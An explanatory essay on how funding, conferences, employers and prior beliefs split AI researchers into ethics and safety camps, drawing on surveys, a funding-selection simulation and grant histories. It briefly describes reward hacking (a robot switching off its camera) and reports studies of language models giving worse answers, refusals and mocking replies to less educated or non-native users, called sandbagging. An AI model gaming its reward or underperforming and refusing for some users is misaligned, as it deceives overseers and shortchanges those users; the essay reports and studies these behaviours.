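# How funding, venues, jobs and politics sorted AI researchers into ethics and safety

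## Two research communities and the people between them

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers who study how artificial intelligence can do harm. AI ethics researchers focus on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI systems already in use, such as a hiring tool that scores women lower or a welfare decision that nobody can appeal. AI safety researchers focus on keeping increasingly capable AI systems under control and preventing catastrophic outcomes, for instance from a system that pursues a goal its designers never intended and resists correction. Both began to take shape as organised fields in the mid-2010s. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "two dominant yet divisive camps".

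The names "ethics" and "safety" make more sense as labels for groups of people who write together, attend the same conferences and compete for the same jobs than as descriptions of what each group studies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that concern for people in the distant future is itself an ethical position, and that a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it misjudges.

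### Where each community came from

AI ethics drew on several disciplines. Computer scientists brought algorithmic fairness, the study of whether a program's errors and decisions fall evenly on different groups. Legal scholars brought discrimination law, and social scientists brought science and technology studies, which examines how institutions and machines shape each other. This background led ethics researchers to diagnose harmful systems differently from safety researchers. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025) in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to see a system that reproduces historical inequality.

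AI safety has a philosophical root and a technical one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people might not be able to control a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than they are. Both considered this an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort, took up the argument and supplied some of the field's early money and people.

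The movement's reasoning is based on expected value. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, on average, 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive, and far more counting the generations who would otherwise never exist. Donors will rank such work above most charities only if they accept both the probabilities and that way of counting.

The technical root is machine learning, where researchers were already studying robustness (whether a system copes with unfamiliar inputs) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward).

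The ethics and safety literatures still differ in the topics they cover. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers and found injustice, legal recourse and facial recognition almost only on the ethics side, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks almost only on the safety side. Concerns about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance appeared in both.

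The main dates up to 2023 are these:

- December 2014: Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. The announcement by Hardt and Barocas, in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, took its cue from a White House report of that year, which had warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate even when nobody meant them to. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil attended. In a post on her blog, mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), she recalled that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else, as far as she knew, had them in view.
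- July 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, announced the first large round of safety grants. It chose 37 teams from almost 300 proposals and planned to pay them about $7 million over three years, according to Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*. The money came from Elon Musk and from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.
- June 2016: Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of practical safety problems, Amodei, Olah and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).
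- August 2016: Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Among the benefits that Open Philanthropy (2016) expected was "establishing AI safety research as a field".
- February 2018: The fairness workshops grew into a conference, FAT* (FAccT since 2020), at New York University. A press release from ACM FAccT promised 17 papers and over 450 attendees, and listed Google and Facebook Research among the funders. The proceedings, in PMLR, include Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of how commercial face-analysis products failed most often on darker-skinned women.
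- December 2020 to February 2021: Google ended the employment of Gebru and then of Margaret Mitchell, who together led its Ethical AI team.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a number of ethics researchers attacked it for dwelling on speculative risks.

The Google dispute was between ethics researchers and their employer. After the 2023 letter, the two communities argued with each other publicly, and within days Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) divided the industry into factions. Roytburg and Miller find two persistent complaints behind the argument. The first, common among ethics researchers, is that talk of extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms. The second, from an engineering point of view, is that a call for "justice" or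 "inclusivity" may be right but still give the person training a model nothing definite to do.

In 2016 the division between the fields was polite. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness, privacy and policy, but that they were studying "another class of problem", accidents. They named five problems of this kind. A system may cause side effects that its objective ignores. It may also engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in the measure of success. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work takes too much time or money to do often. Safe exploration concerns systems that must try things out to learn, and distributional shift concerns systems that meet conditions unlike those of their training.

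Roytburg and Miller read this list as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's worries turned into a technical agenda. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) said that accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Both readings can be true, and the list may have caught on partly because the paper was useful to people with very different beliefs about extinction.

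Their definition of an accident is also wider than the courteous line suggests. It covers cases in which a designer has an objective in mind and the deployed system produces "harmful and unexpected results". Many fairness failures fit that definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) builds on this overlap by matching three of the 2016 problems to real deployed systems and looking for what the original framework leaves out.

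### A problem that both could claim

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether language models give some people worse answers than others. They used three models of the time, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B. Before each multiple-choice question, they put a short biography of an imaginary user, varying the user's education, command of English and country. Of the questions, 817 were about common misconceptions and 1,000 came from science exams.

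On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers, with the largest drop for users who were both. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it was given no biography. The researchers read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated ones.

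Safety researchers already called part of this "sandbagging", the term Ethan Perez and colleagues used in 2022 for a model giving less accurate answers to users who seemed uneducated. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, also describes it that way. Poole-Dayan and colleagues use the word too, but they describe the harm in terms from fairness research, as "allocation harm" (some people get less reliable information) and "representation harm" (the model mocks them).

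They also suggest two causes. The training data may carry people's prejudice against non-native speakers, which is the sort of cause an ethics researcher looks for. Or the training method may be at fault, because developers tune models on human ratings, and raters who cannot check an answer may reward the one that agrees with them. A safety researcher would recognise that as a badly specified objective.

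The size of the effect is unsettled. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports that an attempt to reproduce the 2022 result on other models found no significant difference between educated and uneducated users. The biographies are also artificial, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that some are caricatures.

Newer evidence does not rely on biographies. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese prompts into English at controlled levels of fluency and gave 34 open-weight models a sample of 5,000. The models did not copy misspellings into their replies, but prompts with weak vocabulary or organisation got replies that were weak in the same respects. Each one-point gain in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. These effects are small,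 though they add up across several aspects. Another model graded the replies, and its grades agreed only moderately with those of human judges. On this evidence, the problem looks real but milder than the 2024 figures for Claude suggest.

A researcher who takes up this topic could propose much the same experiments to an ethics funder or a safety funder, and send the results to FAccT or a safety workshop.

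### Boundary researchers and three kinds of sorting

A boundary researcher is someone with work or contacts in both communities. Sorting is any process that leaves fewer people between the two groups and more people inside one of them. Political scientists use the related term "ideological sorting" when opinions become packed into mutually exclusive groups. Bristow and colleagues warn that this sorting removes "surprising validators", people who can make one group's views intelligible to the other.

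Imagine thirty researchers who study unequal answers from language models. Ten treat the inequality only as a fairness problem, ten only as a safety problem, and ten as both.

Selection is sorting in which nobody changes their views, but some kinds of people get more money, posts or publications than others. Suppose that of thirty researchers, twenty specialize in either fairness or safety and ten work between the two. One funder backs proposals squarely within fairness, and another backs proposals squarely within safety. After five years all thirty hold the same views as before, but the specialists have more students and publications than the ten in the middle.

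Conversion is sorting in which a researcher changes topic, vocabulary or self-description to suit a funder, venue or employer. One of the ten in the middle rewrites her proposal so that unequal answers become a case of scalable oversight, drops her planned interviews with users, and after the grant comes through starts calling herself an alignment researcher. (Had a good argument changed her mind, that would be ordinary persuasion, and the word would not apply.)

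Exit is the form of sorting in which people between the two groups leave the field altogether. One of them might get tired of explaining himself to two sets of reviewers, for example, and take a job in fraud detection at a bank.

The three can overlap, since a researcher who keeps losing grants may well leave. But conversion requires pressure, in the sense that a researcher must stand to gain by changing or lose by staying put. Selection can happen without pressure, because a funder can back the work it understands best without demanding anything of applicants.

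The three explanations also have different practical consequences. If selection is why few people work on both ethics and safety, researchers would be ready to do such work once funders paid for it. If exit is the reason, funders would have to train newcomers or win back those who left. If conversion was common, published papers are a poor guide to what their authors think, which would weaken much of the evidence cited about the divide.

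### The rival answers

Which forces did the sorting, and what evidence could tell them apart? People who have written about the divide, or lived through it, give answers of roughly these kinds:

- Funders did it, by paying for AI safety as a field of its own.
- Conferences and forums did it, through rules and reviewing habits that favoured one kind of work.
- Employers did it, through whom they hired, kept and dismissed.
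- Politics did it, because public quarrels made it costly to be seen with the other side.
- Researchers' prior beliefs did it, above all about whether uncontrollable AI is likely, and the money and institutions followed.
- Little sorting took place, because the two camps are mostly a caricature of a more varied field.

Hardly anyone accepts only one of these explanations. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), for example, describes financial interests and competition as contributing causes but calls it simplistic to blame them alone.

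In the network that Roytburg and Miller built from conference papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same group, a share known as homophily. We would expect a high figure under every answer on the list except the last, so a snapshot of the field cannot settle the matter.

Records that follow the same people over time are more useful. If selection is at work, individual researchers should keep the same topics while their careers diverge. Conversion should show up as a change of vocabulary around the time of a grant application or a new job, and exit as names that disappear from both literatures. Dates can help separate the effects of money from those of belief, because the grants of 2015 cannot have caused a disagreement that was already sharp before them. The best comparison would be between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed it, but funders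 seldom publish the names of rejected applicants.

Little research of this kind exists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the institutional and incentive causes to sociological fieldwork, which they did not do. Bo and colleagues come closer. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, many of whom described tensions with mentors, institutions or sectors. But they were studying the use of human participants in research, and they recruited people who were still active in the field, so their sample excluded anyone who had left.

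## The view that money and institutions made the camps

People who think resources made the two camps point out that each community got the salaries, colleagues, students and publication venues a research career needs from largely separate sources. AI safety grew with philanthropic money, above all from Open Philanthropy, which has put $336 million into safety research according to AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. AI ethics relied more on universities and technology companies. On this view, a graduate student in 2016 who worried about both biased and uncontrollable systems found two separate groups of funders and joined whichever camp accepted her.

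People who hold this view disagree about whose money mattered. Some blame wealthy donors who wanted an AI safety field to exist, while others blame technology companies, which funded and employed people in both communities.

### How AI safety recruits and keeps people

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, examined the donors' side in "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety". The paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Ahmed's group calls AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. A CITP talk notice lists the four sites they studied: web forums and career advising, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They claim that building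 the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

Ahmed's team began its research in 2022 with a list of grants from the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, had set up and which gave generously to AI safety. Ahmed told Justin Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that she had noticed a tight-knit group with these interests at events around Berkeley for years and expected the new money to boost it. The team also looked at how outsiders joined the group. In a companion study, they asked people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue human values, about their daily work.

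Career advice was one way into AI safety. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career service with a large job board. The service ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglect. As Ahmed summarised its early pitch, everybody was working on ethics and nobody on safety from existential risk. If she is right, the service was using the division between the two communities as a reason to join the safety community.

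The forums then gave people a reason to stay. Ahmed thinks many newcomers mainly wanted somewhere to discuss these fears without being laughed at. People in effective altruism T-shirts would tell her they did not agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Its members tended to come from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

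Forecasting creates urgency, because someone who expects AI to bring disaster or utopia in three to five years has a reason to change careers now and little reason to start a slow project on welfare offices. Ahmed adds that the community has its own polling organisations, which send journalists and policymakers figures on how many people fear extinction.

Research papers bring people into the safety community because the entry requirements are low. Members post work on the forums without peer review and build on each other's posts quickly, and much of the labour is unpaid. A newcomer can get noticed without a doctorate or a journal editor's support. But the recognition comes from inside the community and may count for little with a hiring committee elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that working outside academia freed safety researchers from its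 baggage but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths.

Prize competitions reach people who would never write a grant proposal. Around 2022, contests advertised on the forums offered $20,000 for arguments about AI safety and $100,000 for imagined futures. Entrants had to spend some weeks thinking about the community's question in its own terms, and the organisers learned who was good at it.

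Insiders say much the same about recruitment, with less suspicion. *Why field builders need more skin in the game*, a post on LessWrong, refers to "the classic EA pyramid scheme argument", which holds that a person who brings in two others has doubled their impact. It warns that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would be left to do the research. *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, an index of forum posts, lists one from 2024 titled "2022 AI Alignment Course: 5→37% working on AI safety". But people who sign up for an alignment course were already inclined to work on AI safety, and some would have done so without it.

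Ahmed's account of recruitment is convincing, but it is weaker as an explanation of the split. Her group started from a funder's grant list, so they were bound to find funding ties, and they did not apply the same analysis to AI ethics, which has its own conferences, reading lists and patrons. Ahmed also recalls that the AI safety community was tightly clustered before the Future Fund existed.

Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund closed, which provided a rough test of whether the field depended on his money. Ahmed had asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the whole community had dissolved a year later. She told Hendrix that by 2024 the opposite had happened, so the field did not depend on this donor. It is harder to say whether it depended on donors in general, because other philanthropies kept funding it and OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in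 the same month as the bankruptcy, made many more people worry about AI.

One detail from her interviews fits selection better than conversion. The Future Fund paid to free some computer science professors from a term's teaching so that they could do safety research. She said they thought of the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". Such professors may publish more on safety than colleagues who spent the term teaching, without changing any of their opinions.

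### Gebru and Torres on donors and ideology

Timnit Gebru, whose employment at Google ended in 2020, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres go much further in the same issue of First Monday. They argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also say that AGI's supporters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised people. Torres spent ten years in the movement that the two now criticise, much of that time working on AI safety.

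They call the ideology TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements either hope that technology will remake or replace the human body or give great weight to people who may live in the far future. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) traces one of the links through Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2002 he introduced the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity's potential to develop into something posthuman. A year later he argued that settling space would be so valuable that protecting the chance of it should be our top moral priority.

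In this account, money is used to spread an ideology. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue, told Hendrix that the movement's donors had built a "funnel" that draws scientists and policy people towards one set of beliefs, partly through Washington fellowships. Some effective altruists have also worried about concentrated funding. *Democratising Risk*, a post on their own forum, called for funding decisions to be transparent and controlled from below.

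Safety researchers reply that this is an attack on motives, and that whether people could lose control of a very capable system depends on the system, not on who paid for the research. They also complain that the acronym lumps distinct ideas together. An effective altruist may spend her life on malaria nets, and a person can fear extinction without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

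The critics themselves give the second complaint some support. Torres told Hendrix that many employees of the leading AI companies reject these visions or are unaware of them, and mentioned contacts at Google DeepMind who are critical of the whole outlook. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. The label may therefore fit the field's founders better than its later recruits.

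The reply about motives seems right, but it doesn't explain the size of the field. Researchers can be right about their subject even if their field owes its size to a handful of donors. Explaining why there are a thousand safety researchers rather than fifty requires looking at who funded them.

Gebru and Torres are also hard to use as evidence that resources came first, because Torres holds that the profit motive explains half or less of what the AI companies do. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, started the company because they believed superintelligence would be the pivotal event in history, and Google bought it later in the hope of profit. In this account, belief came first and money then increased its influence. Torres departs from the safety community's own account mainly in thinking the belief is a bad one.

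Funding records may also understate these ties. A philosopher asked Ahmed whether the community had a culture of disclosure of the kind now expected of tobacco-funded research, and she said it was closer to the opposite. She and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism.

### Companies as funders of both communities

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google manager, is similarly suspicious of companies. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power, both held by a few large companies. Academics who want to study modern AI therefore depend on those companies, which gives the companies influence over what universities study and what the public learns about the industry. Whittaker compares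 this with the military's past influence over research and warns that it leaves critical researchers, inside and outside universities, in a treacherous position.

Her argument implies that researchers' dependence on companies should vary with their methods. A researcher who trains large models or tests unreleased ones needs a company's help, while a sociologist who interviews benefit claimants does not. If companies sorted researchers through this dependence, they would have favoured technical work over critical work. That distinction divides AI ethics itself, between the people who write fairness metrics and the people who ask whether a system should exist, and does not obviously separate ethics from safety.

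Some researchers have described this kind of pressure. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science will publish. They gathered papers that had struggled to get published elsewhere, and Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often objected because the papers named power or were negative about the community. Researchers whose papers were rejected are not neutral witnesses, however, and reviewers reject most submissions.

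Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to count the tech industry's ties to academia, using the tobacco industry as their model. From 1954, American cigarette makers funded independent science through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million in support, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Many of the papers were good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive, but funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. The council could thus shift a field's attention without falsifying results.

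To see how far technology companies had a similar influence, Abdalla and Abdalla searched the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for evidence of money from any of 14 companies, including OpenAI. In the table below, "direct funding" means a grant or award, and "any tie" also includes graduate fellowships, consulting, internships and past jobs. The percentages exclude professors who had published too little about themselves to classify.

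| Professors | Direct funding | Any tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper, 2015–2020 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

They also searched *Nature* and *Science* for position papers on the social effects of AI and found 17. Ten had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies.

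The figure people remember, 97%, counts a summer internship twenty years ago the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify another 16 professors with ethics papers. If none of the 16 had direct funding, the 58% would fall to 39%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 71%. All four universities are also elite, as Abdalla and Abdalla point out, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

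The middle row matters most for the question of sorting, because it shows that professors with an ethics paper were no more likely to have direct company funding than AI professors in general. The companies seem to have been funding AI faculties, ethicists included, rather than seeking out ethicists. The study also doesn't separate safety researchers from anyone else. It found company money nearly everywhere, so that money is unlikely to explain why some researchers went into ethics and others into safety.

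Academics who read early drafts objected that peer review would catch any bias. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that medicine had peer review too, and nobody there thinks it solved the tobacco problem. Their reply is fair, because reviewers cannot judge papers that were never written for lack of funding. Abdalla and Abdalla themselves raise several of the stronger objections to the tobacco analogy. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, the damage done by a recommendation algorithm is far harder to establish than a death from lung cancer, and researchers often need a company's permission to study its systems at all. Most importantly, litigation forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, and nothing comparable exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla make no claim about intent.

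They expect professors who seek company funding to bend their work towards what companies like, but they did not measure whether this kind of conversion happens. Their clearest evidence of pressure concerns company staff rather than professors. In leaked documents, Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone".

### How selection could do it alone

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, illustrate selection with a medical disaster. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown was cautious, and his group tested the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the faster method. When Winkle found signs of deadly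 side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, whose views had not changed, went on publishing, organising conferences and advising regulators. By the time a large trial showed in 1989 that the drugs raised the risk of death, they had killed at least tens of thousands of people.

The companies had no need to corrupt Morganroth. They found someone who already believed what suited them and made him productive.

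Holman and Bruner then built a simulation in which corruption is impossible by design. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. It works like this:

- Each researcher has a slightly biased method. The success rates that she observes are random draws from a normal distribution around the true rates, so to some researchers the drug looks better.
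- In each round she runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option she currently thinks superior. She and her contacts share results and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
- In each round there is a 2% chance that someone leaves. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, *k*, with probability E*ₖ*/ΣE, where E*ₖ* is the number of trials that *k* runs per round and ΣE is the total for everyone already there.
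- A company gives extra trials to any researcher whose method makes the drug look better than some threshold, for instance 48%.

The third step accounts for much of the effect. Suppose 19 researchers remain and each runs 75 trials. Each then has about a 5% chance of training the newcomer. If a company pays one of them to run 100 more trials, her chance rises to 175 in 1,525, or about 11%. Her method then spreads, along with the belief it supports.

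In the simulations, company funding made the community less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding increased the effect. When all the researchers used the same method, the money had no such effect, because the company had nobody to favour. Holman and Bruner then added a public agency that funded the most productive researchers on merit. This made things worse, because company money had helped make those researchers productive. The agency helped only when it ignored trials that the company had paid for.

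The parallel with AI is partial. A drug company wants one particular answer, and in the model that answer is wrong. Ethics and safety have different funders, who want different things, and no trial can show that one field is correct. But methods pass from teacher to student in much the same way. Well-funded safety and ethics researchers train more researchers in their own fields, and an impartial agency that rewards long publication lists will favour both groups over people in between who had fewer grants to begin with.

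A modest difference in grant success rates could be enough to shrink the share of researchers who work on both safety and ethics, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 100 researchers, 30 work on safety, 30 on ethics and 40 on both. Proposals that fit a single label succeed 25% of the time, and mixed proposals 15%, perhaps because each reviewer finds half of a mixed proposal unfamiliar. After one round, 15 of the 60 single-label researchers and 6 of the 40 mixed ones have grants, so the mixed share has fallen from 40% to about 29%. If only these 21 can compete in the next round, at the same rates, an average of 3.75 single-label researchers and 0.9 mixed ones win grants again, and the mixed share falls to about 19%. Each round multiplies the ratio of mixed to single-label researchers by 0.15/0.25, or 0.6.

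The second drop depends on the rule that losers can never reapply. If everyone could reapply on equal terms, mixed researchers would make up 29% of the winners in every round. Real careers fall between these two cases, since a past grant helps with the next one but a lecturer who loses can usually try again. Selection could also turn into conversion, because a mixed researcher would probably notice that rewriting her proposal under one label raises her chance of winning from 15% to 25%.

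A funder that kept its rejected proposals could use its own files to check whether safety and ethics proposals succeed at different rates. People who did not know the outcomes would label each proposal as safety, ethics or mixed, and the funder would then compare success rates. Detecting a difference between 25% and 15% with reasonable reliability takes about 250 proposals of each kind. The Future of Life Institute's whole 2015 round drew fewer than 300, so several funders would have to pool their records.

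Even then, a gap might only mean that the mixed proposals were worse. Adjusting for reviewers' scores would not rule this in or out, because unfamiliarity could have lowered the scores. A cleaner test would be to write one research plan in three versions, as safety, as ethics and as both, and assign them at random to reviewers who have agreed to take part in a test of grant reviewing. The explanation would be in doubt if the mixed version scored as well as the others. It would also be in doubt if the files showed that hardly anyone had submitted mixed work, since a funder cannot select against proposals it never receives. The shortage would then have arisen earlier, from researchers' own beliefs or from their guesses about what funders wanted.

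## The view that researchers disagreed first and money followed

On a rival view, some researchers expected AI to escape human control and others thought this remote or impossible, so they chose different problems before either attracted much funding. Donors later backed the people who already agreed with them. The separate funders and co-authors would then be a result of the split rather than its cause.

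In the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Kelsey Piper (2022) described the two groups by the problems they had chosen. Both had teams in universities and major AI labs, though fewer labs had an alignment team. Her example of the bias that ethics teams studied was a system that denies women the credit limits it gives equally qualified men.

The credit example shows why each group could think the other's work beside the point, even without funders' influence. A lender's system may be a linear model, a formula that adds up weighted facts about an applicant. Fairness researchers study these formulas because lenders use them to make decisions about real people. Someone who fears a machine that can outwit its makers will think a linear model far too simple to be dangerous, and research on it minor. A fairness researcher who thinks no machine could outwit its makers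 will see alignment as the study of something that doesn't exist.

### How far apart the beliefs are

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work through their differences. The worried participants, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting events, put it at 0.12%. The two sides converged very little during the exercise.

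Even a gap this wide does not determine what a person should work on. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, the worried group's figure would mean 1.6 billion deaths on average, and the sceptics' figure 9.6 million. That is still a very large number, so a sceptic who reasoned purely by expected value might choose AI safety anyway. A researcher who chose fairness because the probability was low must also have distrusted this kind of arithmetic or doubted that research done now could reduce the risk. So if beliefs led researchers into different fields, their forecasts were probably only one of several beliefs that mattered.

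AI researchers in general fall between these extremes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment above 10%. For one version of the question, which 1,321 people answered, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

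People who attend events on the subject give much higher estimates. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026, and their median estimate was 25%. At the public event at Harvard, the audience's average was 50.5% before the discussion began. The questions differed somewhat, and AI had progressed for more than two years since the 2023 answers. Still, we would expect this pattern if the safety community attracts people who already hold the belief, or if newcomers adopt it after joining. The Harvard figure slightly favours the first explanation, since the audience had not yet heard the speakers, though many had surely met the arguments elsewhere.

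Readers of the leaders' survey raised the same point on the Effective Altruism Forum. One complained that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas. Another said that people who worry about present-day AI but don't think AGI is imminent often call themselves "AI ethicists" and would be unlikely to come to such a summit. If so, researchers' forecasts about AGI affect what they call themselves.

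The leaders' answers also provide a better test of whether beliefs or money shaped priorities, because these people had access to much the same funders. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. The comparison is rough, with 59 respondents, but the resource explanation doesn't obviously explain this link between forecasts and priorities within a single community.

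Surveys that ask about worries instead of probabilities get different results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 AI researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. When asked an open question about their biggest worry, 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, and 4.5% bias. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

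These figures are compatible with the 2023 survey, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud next year. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the earlier survey treated researchers as forecasters and left no room for other ways of describing a risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich similarly doubted that most respondents to the 2023 survey had done a careful risk analysis. A weakness of the 2024 survey is its response rate of 7.6%.

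The 2024 answers suggest that both communities grew from people with unusual priorities, since few AI researchers put either bias or loss of control first. Anyone who built a career on either worry was already in a minority. This fits the view that researchers disagreed before the money came, but a few donors can also easily enlarge a small minority.

### Evidence that the beliefs overlap

Some recent work has found less disagreement about danger than one would expect if differing beliefs had split researchers into ethics and safety. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks with 272 experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their ratings. Their average severity ratings for dangerous AI capabilities and for false information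 were almost the same, at 3.49 and 3.44 out of five. When the experts picked their three greatest concerns, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, while 23.5% chose concentration of power and 22.1% chose disinformation.

However, these averages could come from two opposed camps or from one group of people who worry about everything. The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own areas of expertise.

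Bo and colleagues asked their 93 respondents to rate the severity of four scenarios, including human extinction and biased decisions. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers largely agreed. They differed more over methods. Technical researchers saw less advantage in studies with human participants than sociotechnical researchers did, and they collaborated across disciplines less often than the other groups.

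This is the most direct evidence against the belief explanation, since it suggests that people who agree about the dangers can still separate because they trust different kinds of evidence. But it is weakened by the sample, which Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which aims to bring the communities together. Researchers who think extinction talk is absurd, or that fairness research is trivial, have little reason to attend.

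### Knowledge, forecasts or values

If beliefs did sort researchers, the kind of belief affects how long the split might last. Teaching could close a gap in knowledge, and a disagreement over forecasts could shrink as AI develops, but a conflict of values might last indefinitely.

Field (2025) argues in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that knowledge plays a large part in the disagreement. Field surveyed 111 people, most of them academic AI researchers, and found that their answers clustered into two outlooks, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The table gives average agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

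| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

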